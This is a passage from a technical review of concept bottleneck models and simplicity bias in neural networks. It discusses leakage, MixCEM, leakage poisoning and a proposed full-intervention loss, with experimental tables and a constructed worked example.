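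The penalty reduced the joint model's OIS on CUB from 4.69 to about 2.0. Without the half of the concepts that best predicted the label, the measured leakage was much higher, but the penalty still reduced it from 16.3 to 13.2. These scores are hard to interpret because an independent model that passed only 0/1 values to f scored 3.77, although such a model cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition. They had criticised the OIS for this problem, and for varying widely when they repeated it on the same model.

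In the intervention tests, Galliamov and colleagues corrected concept groups in random order. Accuracy rose steadily for the models with the penalty, while the ordinary joint model's curve dipped in the middle. Averaged over the whole curve, the joint model's accuracy was 84.8% without the penalty and about 92% with it on AwA2, and 54.4% and about 65% on CUB. A rising curve that starts at 72.7% cannot average 65%, so the improvement on CUB is less certain, though the two tests may have used different models.

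The proposed mechanism is also less clear than it appears from the loss. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the concept representations held less information about the image in ordinary CBMs than in those trained with the penalty. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise, and that the penalty leaves more information about the label. If so, the improvement in corrections depended on what information the slots held and whether f could use it after a correction, not just on how much they held.

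### When leaked information becomes misleading

All these tests used images similar to the training images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that when images differ from the training images, correcting concepts often helps much less than expected in models that let extra information reach f. Corrections should be especially valuable on such images because, for example, a radiologist can still recognise a bone spur in scans from a noisier machine, but the network often cannot.

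The problem comes from the part of the representation that corrections leave unchanged. In a CEM, this part is the "present" and "absent" vectors, which the network computes from the image. Suppose f learned from vectors whose entries lay between −1 and 1, and noise in the photograph pushes one entry to 4. If that entry has a weight of 0.5 for the wrong species, it adds 2 to that species' score. Correcting the concept switches to the other vector, but this may not remove the error because that vector comes from the same noisy photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

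In a two-dimensional plot, the CEM's representations of normal and noisy bird photographs formed separate groups, which stayed apart even after every concept was corrected. In an ordinary bottleneck, each correction sets a slot to the same constant for every image, so once every concept was corrected, accuracy was the same on noisy images as on normal ones. That accuracy is low, though, if the concepts are incomplete. The CEM keeps information about missing concepts after a correction, which helps on familiar images but also exposes it to poisoning on unfamiliar ones.

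The researchers proposed a minimum standard, which they called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concepts' true values. If it falls below this level, the rest of its representation is reducing accuracy more than improving it.

### MixCEM

Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), lets information leak only when the model is confident about the concept. Each concept has a "present" and an "absent" vector that are the same for every image, written c̄ᵢ⁺ and c̄ᵢ⁻. The network also computes a residual vector for each from the image, rᵢ⁺(x) and rᵢ⁻(x). The full "present" vector is

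cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x),

and the "absent" vector has the same form. H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. At p̂ᵢ = 0.99, the model keeps about 92% of the residual. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The model then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does, and a correction selects one of them.

This works if unfamiliar images make concept predictions less certain, as noisy bird photographs did. The correction then selects a nearly constant vector, as in an ordinary bottleneck. After training, the researchers also adjusted the probabilities to better reflect how often the model was right. But if a change in the images leaves the encoder confidently wrong, this formula lets most of the residual through.

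The training loss is

label loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_p × label loss from the constant vectors.

To compute the last term, training uses the true concepts to select the constant vectors and leaves out the residuals. This trains f for the case in which every concept is correct and nothing leaks. Training also applies RandInt with probability 0.25 and sets random residuals to zero, so that f learns to work without them. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 random choices of which residuals to drop.

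The table shows accuracy on normal images before any corrections. The reduced versions keep a quarter of the concepts for CUB and a tenth for AwA2.

| Task | Joint CBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Reduced CUB | 56.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| AwA2 | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Reduced AwA2 | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | 24.2% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

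MixCEM was within about 1.5 points of the best model in every row. On the reduced sets it was far more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, so it still used information beyond its concepts. When the experimenters corrected concepts on normal images, MixCEM matched or outperformed the IntCEM without needing its computationally intensive search during training.

For the main shifted test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added "salt and pepper" noise, which replaces scattered image values with extreme ones. Before any corrections, corrupting 5% of the pixels lowered MixCEM's accuracy on the reduced CUB set from 74.5% to 29.7%. The CEM's accuracy with the same noise was 24.1%. MixCEM's advantage grew with corrections. On the reduced AwA2 set, they report improvements of up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over the IntCEM.

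MixCEM was the only model with a route for extra information that usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, which the researchers attributed to unreliable concept labels. On the reduced AwA2 set and CelebA, it exceeded the standard after all corrections, so some of the leaked information was still useful on noisy images. MixCEM's advantage also held on blurred, shrunken and geometrically distorted images, and when a model trained on handwritten digits was given coloured digits from real scenes.

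Another test used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background predicts the species during training but not at test time. With incomplete concepts, the fully corrected MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than IntCEM. With complete concepts and no corrections, MixCEM did worse than a Probabilistic CBM, which has no residual through which the background can reach f.

MixCEM still has a residual, so its results are evidence against the view that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They support limiting when f can use leaked information. But the design changes several things at once, so the filter on the residual may not explain all of the improvement. RandInt helped MixCEM much less than it had helped CEMs. More surprisingly, MixCEM still responded strongly to corrections with λ_c set to zero, as long as λ_p was above zero. The loss on fully corrected concepts can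 apparently make corrections work without a separate concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this further in June 2026.

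## 2022 to 2026: where the preference for simple functions holds and where it fails

Most of the early evidence for simplicity bias came from tiny networks or from artificial data in which the researchers knew which feature was simpler. In a concept-based model, it's not obvious whether the species is simpler to predict from the concept slots or from the residual, and the answer could change with the network or the training set. From 2022, several groups tested what the preference for simple functions depends on, and found settings where it weakens and some where it reverses.

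### Parameter space or gradient descent

If most parameter settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, almost any training method will find a simple function. Otherwise, gradient descent must itself be biased toward them.

The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, favours the first explanation. It holds that, among parameter settings with no training errors, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. The most direct test is "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. Finding a function with probability p takes about 1/p guesses, so one with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about a trillion. Guess and check is therefore feasible only for very small training sets.

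Earlier tests had disagreed on whether typical solutions generalise as well as those found by SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess and check with up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics with much larger training sets, and in many of their models the typical solution generalised about as well as SGD's or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the number of training examples explained the difference.

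The experiments used image networks in which every weight was either 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks was finite. The smallest had 75,958 weights. A program moved through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and kept a running estimate of how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepted moves towards common combinations less often, so it eventually visited all combinations about equally and the estimates settled. The most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors is roughly what guess and check would produce.

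The table compares it with gradient descent for the smallest network. "Full gradient descent" uses every training image at each step instead of a small batch. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random solution | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
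| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 images, gradient descent had a large advantage. Pakman and colleagues conclude that this advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap did narrow between 30 and 300 images in every comparison. But between 300 and 600 it widened in four of the twelve comparisons, and gradient descent was still at least five percentage points ahead in all of them. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the trend look stronger. On MNIST, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. It's therefore a guess that the gap would close with tens of thousands of images.

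Full gradient descent usually did at least as well as SGD, so the random choice of batches can't explain the advantage of training, which apparently comes from something about following the slope of the loss.

There is also evidence that the parameter-function map matters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias towards simple functions in random networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, moving the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, weakened this bias and made generalisation worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. But the chaotic regime may also affect how gradient descent behaves, so the result doesn't rule out a contribution from training.

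Both causes therefore seem real, and how much each contributes depends on the amount of data. But the volume experiment measured test accuracy, not which features a network used. A label predictor that uses the concept slots could have the same test accuracy as one that uses the residual, so we can't predict from either cause alone which predictor training will produce.

### When the simple feature is also the strong one

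Shah and colleagues had proved, for one artificial kind of data, that a network relies mainly on a linear feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In their setting, each input coordinate is a feature, and the coordinates are independent given the label. A single cut separates the two classes in the first coordinate, x₁, which is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other. One or more other coordinates also determine the label, but only with more than one cut.

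They proved that the trained network computes, up to a constant factor,

f(x) = φ(1 + γx₁) − φ(1 − γx₁),

where φ(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Only x₁ appears in the formula, so the complex coordinates have no effect on the output, even if there are thousands of them.

The proof uses an earlier result by Chizat and Bach that training in this setting converges to the function with the largest margin for a fixed overall size of the weights. The margin is the network's score for the correct class on the example where that score is lowest. The network drops the complex coordinates because they can't increase the margin.

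The theorem requires γ to be at least 1, so the two classes are at least 2 apart in the simple coordinate. Its assumptions about the other coordinates put the classes at most 1 apart there. The simple feature is therefore also the strongest, and the theorem does not cover cases where the simple feature is weak. It also assumes one infinitely wide hidden layer, starting weights from which the network can learn new features (the "rich" regime), and training that converges. In the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move, Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result only for one dataset, with γ at least 7.

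They also tested real photographs, using a ResNet-50, an established image network, to turn each one into 2,048 numbers. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers, then looked for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional space that determined its answer. To check a set of directions, they combined the numbers from two images, taking the components along those directions from image A and the rest from image B.

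| Dataset | Directions from A | Accuracy on unmixed images | Answer matches A's label | Answer matches B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

A few chosen directions nearly always determined the predicted class, although a separate network could still classify images well from the remaining directions. Replacing everything except the chosen directions changed the original network's raw scores by 25% to 39%, whereas the theorem predicts no change.

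Independently trained networks also tended to fail on the same examples. On each dataset, the less accurate network got wrong at least 93% of the examples that the more accurate one got wrong. When Morwani and colleagues removed the first network's main directions before training a second one, the overlap fell to between 79% and 94%.

These directions are simple as functions of the ResNet's output, but not necessarily as functions of the pixels. Similarly, the label predictor in a concept-based model takes the encoder's output as its input. Even if the encoder needs many layers to recognise a species, the label predictor can then identify it with a single threshold on that output.

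### The slab experiment

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, repeated the comparison between a linear feature and a slab feature in a small experiment. Their data had one linear attribute and one with five slabs, and either was enough to predict the label. They trained some networks with one attribute randomised and others with both informative, then tested how the loss changed when only one was informative.

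| Informative in training | Change in loss when only the linear attribute remains | Change in loss when only the slab attribute remains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 0.0 | 22.79 |
| Slab only | 26.31 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.0 | 18.84 |

The numbers are multiples of the original loss. For networks trained on both attributes, the loss did not rise when the slabs stopped being informative, but it rose by almost 19 times its original value when the linear attribute stopped being informative. These networks behaved much like networks that had never had a useful slab attribute. The slab attribute was harder but learnable, since networks trained only on slabs learned it.

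Lubana and colleagues also state a general rule that gradient descent produces a network that relies only on the simplest fully predictive attribute. They call this a lemma but give no proof, and it restates earlier findings by Shah and colleagues and others. The slab experiment illustrates the rule with three repetitions on one kind of data.

Their main result is that image networks relying on different features can be connected by a curved path through parameter space along which the loss stays low. They showed this with networks trained on images with and without a small box whose position revealed the label. The training loss therefore doesn't force a network to use one feature instead of the other. It also does little to make a network switch later, since ordinary fine-tuning on images without the box could leave the network relying on it. Similarly, if a label predictor has learned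 to use the residual, a little extra training may not make it use the concepts.

### Activation functions can weaken or reverse the bias

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The common choice is ReLU, the function φ above, which has a single bend. A unit that computed sin(20x) instead would rise and fall about six times as x went from −1 to 1. A network with random weights is therefore much more likely to compute a rapidly changing function if its units use sine instead of ReLU.

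In 2024, Teney and colleagues proposed that simplicity bias depends on a network's activation functions, its skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, and its layer normalisation, which rescales activations. In 2025 they designed activation functions that gave networks a bias towards complex functions, according to Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026). They also found that the best strength of bias varies by task, as Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) report in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. The preference for simple functions is therefore a property of the usual designs, not of neural networks in general.

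Chang and colleagues adjusted the simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of large models that learn from images paired with captions. In the two ResNet versions, they replaced ReLU with a function whose smoothness depends on a number β. At β = 1 it is ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off the bend. In the vision transformer version, they scaled the layer normalisation weights up or down.

To measure the effect, they split images into low-, middle- and high-frequency parts. They gradually mixed more of another image's corresponding part into one of these and recorded how much the model's output changed. Their score is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high frequencies, so a higher score indicates a stronger simplicity bias. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 scored 1.59 with ordinary ReLU and 2.42 at β = 0.6. The vision transformer's score rose from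 2.64 to 3.31 as the scaling factor fell from 1.5 to 0.9.

An older measure, based on how much the output varied between two images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for the ResNet-50 at every β, so someone using only that measure would have concluded that the activation function made no difference. Chang and colleagues describe the deeper ResNet-101 as more biased towards simplicity than the ResNet-50 in one part of the paper and less biased in another. In their measurements, the order of the two networks also reverses after fine-tuning. A single ranking of architectures by simplicity bias is therefore unlikely to be reliable.

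### More data can pay for a more complex function

The rule in Lubana and colleagues' lemma applies when every feature predicts the label perfectly. If the simple feature sometimes predicts the wrong label, a network has to trade simplicity against accuracy. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off using a two-part code.

Suppose someone wants to send a list of labels to a colleague who already has the images. They can first send a function that predicts labels from images and then send the information needed to correct its predictions. The total number of bits is

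L(p) − Σ log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the length of the description of the function p, and the sum runs over the N training examples. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing to correct. The best function is the one with the smallest total.

L(p) is a fixed cost, while the cost of the corrections grows with N. A simple, inaccurate function is therefore best for small training sets, and a complex, accurate one is best for large ones. The switch happens at

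N = (extra bits to describe the complex function) / (bits it saves per label).

In one test, an image's colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit's shape predicts it every time. Encoding each label takes 0.81 bits using colour and none using shape. If the shape function took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would be the better choice once there were more than about 1,230 examples.

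Marty and colleagues couldn't measure a trained network's description length, L(p), directly, so they estimated it from how quickly a network learns. They trained networks on growing subsets of data in which only one feature was informative. At each size, they measured how much worse the network trained on that subset predicted the next examples than the final network did. The sum of these differences estimates L(p), so a function is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

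The experiments tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, with the label depending on whether the digit was at least 5. The first setting compared colour with shape. In the second, the digit gave the right label only 85% of the time, and colour alone was unrelated to the label. A column of black-and-white pixels at the edge of the image showed which of two colour codes applied, so the column and the colour together gave the label. To use this cue, the network had to memorise up to 100 patterns for each colour code.

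As the training set grew, small networks with two hidden layers switched from using colour to using shape in the first setting, and from shape to the edge patterns in the second. They switched at roughly the training-set sizes the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes across all configurations. With noisier colours, the networks needed less data to switch to shape, and with more edge patterns, they needed more data to switch away from shape. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only functions that use one type of feature at a time.

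Such close agreement is impressive, but the test is partly circular. The estimate of simplicity comes from the same kind of network whose choice it then predicts, so it already includes whatever is easy for that kind of network. It can't explain why colour is easier than shape, but it can be used to calculate when greater accuracy outweighs greater ease.

The account also helps explain the result on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, where networks kept using the linear coordinate despite its errors. Correcting those errors on the 40,000 training examples takes about 11,500 bits. This behavior fits the two-part code only if learning the slabs took more bits than that, and Shah and colleagues did not measure how many it took.

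More data also isn't always better in this account. In the second setting, networks used the digit itself only when the training set was of intermediate size, before there was enough data to make the edge patterns worth using. If the same trade-off applies to concept-based models with incomplete concepts, a larger training set could make them more likely to use complicated information about the label that the concepts lack.

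### Photographs and attacks

Chang and colleagues used their adjustable CLIP models to test whether a stronger simplicity bias improves performance. They fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10, then measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set. They also measured accuracy under PGD, an attack that makes the small pixel changes that most increase the model's error. In the table, the "simpler" setting is β = 0.7 for the ResNets and a scaling factor of 0.9 for the transformer.

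| Model | Average accuracy: original | Average accuracy: simpler | Under attack: original | Under attack: simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 41.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 91.8% | 92.7% | 33.9% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.7% | 94.0% | 21.7% | 17.3% |

The simpler models were slightly more accurate on ordinary images but much less accurate under attack. Making the transformer more complex raised its accuracy under attack to 32.5%. This may be because resisting such attacks requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

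The best setting also depended on the images. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the ResNets did best at β = 0.9, with less smoothing than on CIFAR-10, and the transformer did best when it was slightly more complex than the original. Chang and colleagues suggest that these larger, more detailed photographs require more high-frequency information. But they chose the best setting by averaging results on familiar and unfamiliar data. The ResNet-50's score on unfamiliar data fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0, while its score on familiar data rose from 42.5 to 46.2. This is weak evidence that a stronger simplicity bias helps with new conditions.

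### A short rule that is hard to learn

Parity is a useful test because whether it counts as simple depends on the definition of simplicity. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of about half the positions is odd or even. The rule is short because it only needs to list those positions. But the function has a high frequency, since flipping any bit in the subset changes the label. When the inputs are random, knowing all but one of the bits in the subset gives no information about the label.

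Paren trained Transformers, the design behind most language models, and plain multilayer networks on this task. Both learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, although there are 65,536 possible inputs. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training data just as well, so both preferred the rule with the short description.

The plain network and the Transformer differed as the task became harder. With 80,000 examples, the plain network could reliably learn a 22-bit parity. The Transformer got worse with more data if the number of training steps stayed at 10,000. On an 18-bit parity, it reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000, when it could no longer fit the training data. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it reached 100% with 80,000 examples. The two-part code can't predict the failure at 10,000 steps, because it assumes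 that the learner finds the best function, however many steps that takes.

With noisy labels, the Transformer did relatively better. It tended to learn the parity and ignore the wrong labels, while the plain network often memorised them. Paren attributes both this advantage and the difficulty with long parities to a stronger simplicity bias in Transformers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with weight decay and dropout, two common techniques against memorisation that the plain network didn't use.

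One experiment combined five easy features, each a parity of a few bits that predicted the label 60% of the time, with a harder parity that predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both networks generally struggled to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits, even though they could learn a 16-bit parity on its own. The easy features may have kept the networks from learning the better one, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but they also added bits that the networks had to learn to ignore.

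With only two features and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case, provided the Transformer was trained for enough steps. More data and longer training can therefore remove a network's reliance on an easy but less predictive feature.

### What a prediction about simplicity must state

A claim that "the network will choose the simpler solution" needs to specify a measure of simplicity, since parity is simple by one measure and complex by another. It also needs to specify the input to the solution, because a feature that is a complex function of the pixels may be a single direction in the output of an earlier layer.

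Which solution a network is expected to learn also depends on how accurately each one predicts the label. If both are perfect, the slab experiments suggest that the network will learn the simple one, at least when it is also strong. If the simple one makes mistakes, the outcome depends on the number of examples and the length of training. In either case, the architecture, the activation function and the scale of the starting weights matter, and a result for one loss or one type of test image may not hold for another.

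In most of these experiments, the researchers built the competing features into the input, so training did not change how simple each one was. But in a concept-based model, the encoder learns what to put in the slots and the residual while the label predictor learns to use them. Training can therefore change whether the slots or the residual offer the simpler route to the label, so a prediction about the final model has to take the training loss into account.

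## June 2026: the argument that simplicity localises concept information

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that a concept-based model can keep label information that its concepts lack and still respond to corrections. This requires a training loss that penalises wrong labels even when every concept has its true value. On his account, this loss makes the concept slots the simplest place to read the concepts from, and the network's bias towards simple functions leads it to read them there.

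Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the claim that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Labelling concepts for every training image is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Without a concept for scales, for example, a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles. Some researchers use large pretrained models to generate the concepts, but the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He infers that these concept sets are incomplete too, although errors in predicting the concepts could also explain the gap.

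If the concepts lack information about the label, only leakage can supply it. He assumes that better interpretability does not justify a large loss of accuracy, and cites user studies in support. Parisini and colleagues would reject this assumption, since they advise against using these models when the concepts are incomplete.

A common objection is that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's prediction from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept set can't give a full explanation in any model, leaky or not. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case. An incomplete set can't fully explain the true label, but a strict bottleneck's prediction, right or wrong, still depends only on its concept values, unlike a leaky model's.

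### Sufficiency and localisation

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation splits into concept slots and a residual R. In a CEM, for example, each concept's predicted probability is its slot and its pair of vectors is the residual.

The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

The right-hand side is the label information in the image that the true concepts lack. The left-hand side is how much of that information the residual holds. In the biopsy example, where the concepts include tumour grade but not whether the cancer has spread, sufficiency requires R to hold every sign of spread in the image.

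The second condition, localisation, is

I(Y;Ĉᵢ|R,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The right-hand side is what the true value of concept i adds about the label for someone who knows all the other true concepts. The left-hand side is what slot i adds for someone who already has the residual and all the other slots. If the residual contains an exact copy of slot i, the slot adds nothing and the left-hand side is zero. Verghese and colleagues measure how far a model is from each condition by taking the absolute difference between the two sides.

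Espinosa Zarlenga compares localisation to a goal of language model research, which is to find internal features that respond to a single concept. Researchers can use such a feature to change one aspect of a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest.

Localisation, read strictly, is very hard to satisfy. A residual made of 500 continuous activations probably has a different value for every image. If so, it determines the value of every slot, because the encoder computes the slots from the same image. The slots then add no information, and the left-hand side is zero. In a residual post-hoc model the left-hand side is certainly zero, because the model computes its concept scores from the same activations that serve as R. A simple label predictor f might be unable to extract a concept from R, but mutual information does not depend on how hard the extraction is.

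Espinosa Zarlenga writes that a Hybrid CBM may well have benign leakage because it separates its concept numbers from its free activations. But separate activations can hold the same information. He acknowledges that the quantities in the localisation condition are probably intractable to estimate for large representations without strong constraints.

He also acknowledges that the two conditions can't guarantee intervenability. They describe the representation, but the response to a correction also depends on f. An f that ignores the slots won't respond, however well the encoder has arranged the information. But he calls benign leakage "a necessary condition" for a model to be both accurate and intervenable. His argument supports only the weaker claim that a suitable f can be both if the leakage is benign.

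### A loss for the fully corrected model

Localisation is hard to optimise directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a loss that targets sufficiency. For each training image, the encoder produces the slots and the residual as usual. The training program then sets every slot to its true concept value, leaves R unchanged and runs f again. The full-intervention loss is the average label loss from this second run:

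L_int = average of −ln P_f(Y | C, R),

where P_f is the probability that f assigns to the correct label. Training minimises

label loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

This requires only one extra run of f per image. Adding it to a CEM increased training time by about 10%.

L_int combines features of several earlier methods. Like L_int, independent training fits f to predict labels from true concepts, but in an ordinary bottleneck f has no residual. MixCEM's extra loss also uses true concepts but leaves out the residual vectors. L_int includes them, so the encoder can learn to put in R whatever information the true concepts lack.

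Espinosa Zarlenga also describes RandInt as implicitly minimising L_int. RandInt only loosely resembles this, because when there are many concepts it almost never corrects them all at once. It mostly trains f on mixtures of true and predicted concepts, which L_int never uses.

### Why the loss leads to sufficiency

Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising I(Y;R|C), the left-hand side of the sufficiency condition. The proof has four steps:

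1. Let Z be the representation that f receives after every concept has been corrected. Assume that interventions are localised, so that Z consists of the true concepts and a residual, (C, R).
2. The expected cross-entropy loss equals H(Y|Z) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities given Z and f's probabilities. Assume that f is flexible enough to match the true probabilities. The best f then makes the divergence zero, and the loss is H(Y|C,R).
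3. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).
4. H(Y|C) depends only on the data. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y;R|C).

The encoder computes R from the image, so I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C). If it reaches that limit, the residual is sufficient.

If two equally common bird species share every listed concept and differ only in beak length, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the species. L_int can fall to zero if R contains the beak length, but no lower than ln 2, or about 0.69, if R contains nothing about the beak.

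The theorem guarantees only the best value that the model's design allows, which may be below the limit. An ordinary bottleneck has no residual, so I(Y;R|C) is zero whatever the encoder does, and minimising L_int can improve only f. The theorem also applies to L_int alone, with expectations over the true data distribution. In practice, f is also trained to minimise the label loss on uncorrected concepts, using a limited number of images.

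The theorem can't explain localisation, because it assumes in the first step that interventions are localised. A Hybrid CBM satisfies this assumption by design, since a correction writes the true value into the concept's slot and leaves the free activations unchanged. But those activations may contain a copy of the concept. I(Y;R|C) is conditional on the true concepts, so an exact copy of them in R does not change it, and the lowest possible L_int is therefore the same with or without the copy.

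In a CEM, even the assumption that Z includes the true concept may not hold. After a correction, f receives the "present" or the "absent" vector instead of the concept value, so Z includes the true concept only if, as the theorem assumes, the vector can be identified as one or the other.

### The simplicity step

Espinosa Zarlenga uses simplicity bias to explain localisation. He considers a model trained with the usual joint loss plus an extra label loss computed after correcting one concept, such as "black wings". This model could predict the species in two ways.

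In one solution, f reads "black wings" from its slot, and the encoder only has to encode the remaining label information elsewhere in the representation. In the other, f doesn't use the slot, so the encoder must predict "black wings", encode it again somewhere else, and still encode the remaining label information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the first solution "arguably simpler". Since training tends to find simpler solutions, he expects a large weight on L_int to localise the concept information and produce an f that responds to corrections.

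He presents this as a hypothesis. He does not measure the complexity of either solution or specify a measure, although the measures in the literature can disagree. He cites Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who studied random parameters, and Shah and colleagues, who studied features built into the input, for the general tendency. Neither group tested whether a network avoids storing the same information twice.

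According to the argument, a second copy of the wing colour information gives the encoder an extra task. But that task may add almost no complexity. In most of his experiments, the encoder is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such a network may already compute features that reveal wing colour and are useful for other purposes. If those features enter the residual, so does the information about wing colour, and removing it would take extra work. Marty and colleagues similarly expect pretraining to make complex functions easier to learn, because the network's weights already contain some of the necessary structure.

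Mahinpei and colleagues' model with a spare slot also gives some reason for doubt, because its concept slots kept information about the missing concept. But that model was trained without L_int, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

Espinosa Zarlenga cites the MixCEM trained without a concept loss as indirect evidence, because it still responded to corrections. Its training used the true concepts only in simulated corrections and in the loss on the constant vectors. The model had evidently learned what the corrected values meant, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test whether its residual vectors also contained the concepts. The June 2026 paper adds a similar experiment with an otherwise ordinary network.

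### Two coins and three models

The following example, constructed for this reference, separates what accuracy can explain from what requires simplicity. Let C and U be two independent fair coin flips. C is the only concept, and the label is the pair (C, U), so there are four possible labels. The encoder recovers U exactly but gets C wrong one time in ten. It writes its prediction for C into the slot as a 0 or a 1. The residual contains U and may also contain a copy of the prediction for C.

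Training weights the label loss and L_int equally. The same f handles predicted and corrected slots, and its input doesn't directly indicate which kind a slot is. The concept loss is the same for every model below because the slot always contains the same prediction. Losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose first that f ignores the slot and reads C from the copy. The copy is right 90% of the time, so the best f gives it a probability of 0.9. The label loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325. Correcting the slot does not change the copy, so L_int is also 0.325.

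If f reads C only from the slot, its input is right 90% of the time before a correction and always right afterwards. Since the input doesn't indicate whether the value has been corrected, the best f can do is treat it as right with probability 0.95, which is slightly too high for predicted values and slightly too low for corrected ones.

A third model uses both the slot and the copy. If they disagree, someone must have corrected the slot, so f can treat its value as certain. If they agree, the best probability for f to assign to that value is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.947. Even a linear f can approach this behaviour by giving the slot a large positive weight and the copy a smaller negative one.

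| What f uses for C | Label loss | L_int | Total | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.650 | 90% | 90% |
| Slot only | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.397 | 90% | 100% |
| Slot and copy | 0.343 | 0.049 | 0.392 | 90% | 100% |

Ignoring the slot raises the total loss by about 0.25 nats per example, so any training method that finds a good fit will make f use the slot. Accuracy can therefore explain why this model responds to corrections, without any preference for simple functions.

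Simplicity is needed only to remove the copy. The model with both sources has a loss about 0.005 nats lower because the copy helps it detect corrections. Simplicity bias must outweigh this advantage to produce localisation.

The model with the copy also counts against the claim that benign leakage is necessary. It predicts the same label as the slot-only model in every case, so the two have identical intervention curves. Its residual is sufficient because it contains U. But the slot adds no information about the label once the residual is known, whereas localisation requires it to add one bit. A model can therefore be as accurate and as correctable as the encoder's errors allow without being localised.

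The slot-only model does not fully satisfy localisation either. Its slot adds 0.53 bits instead of one because the encoder's prediction is sometimes wrong.

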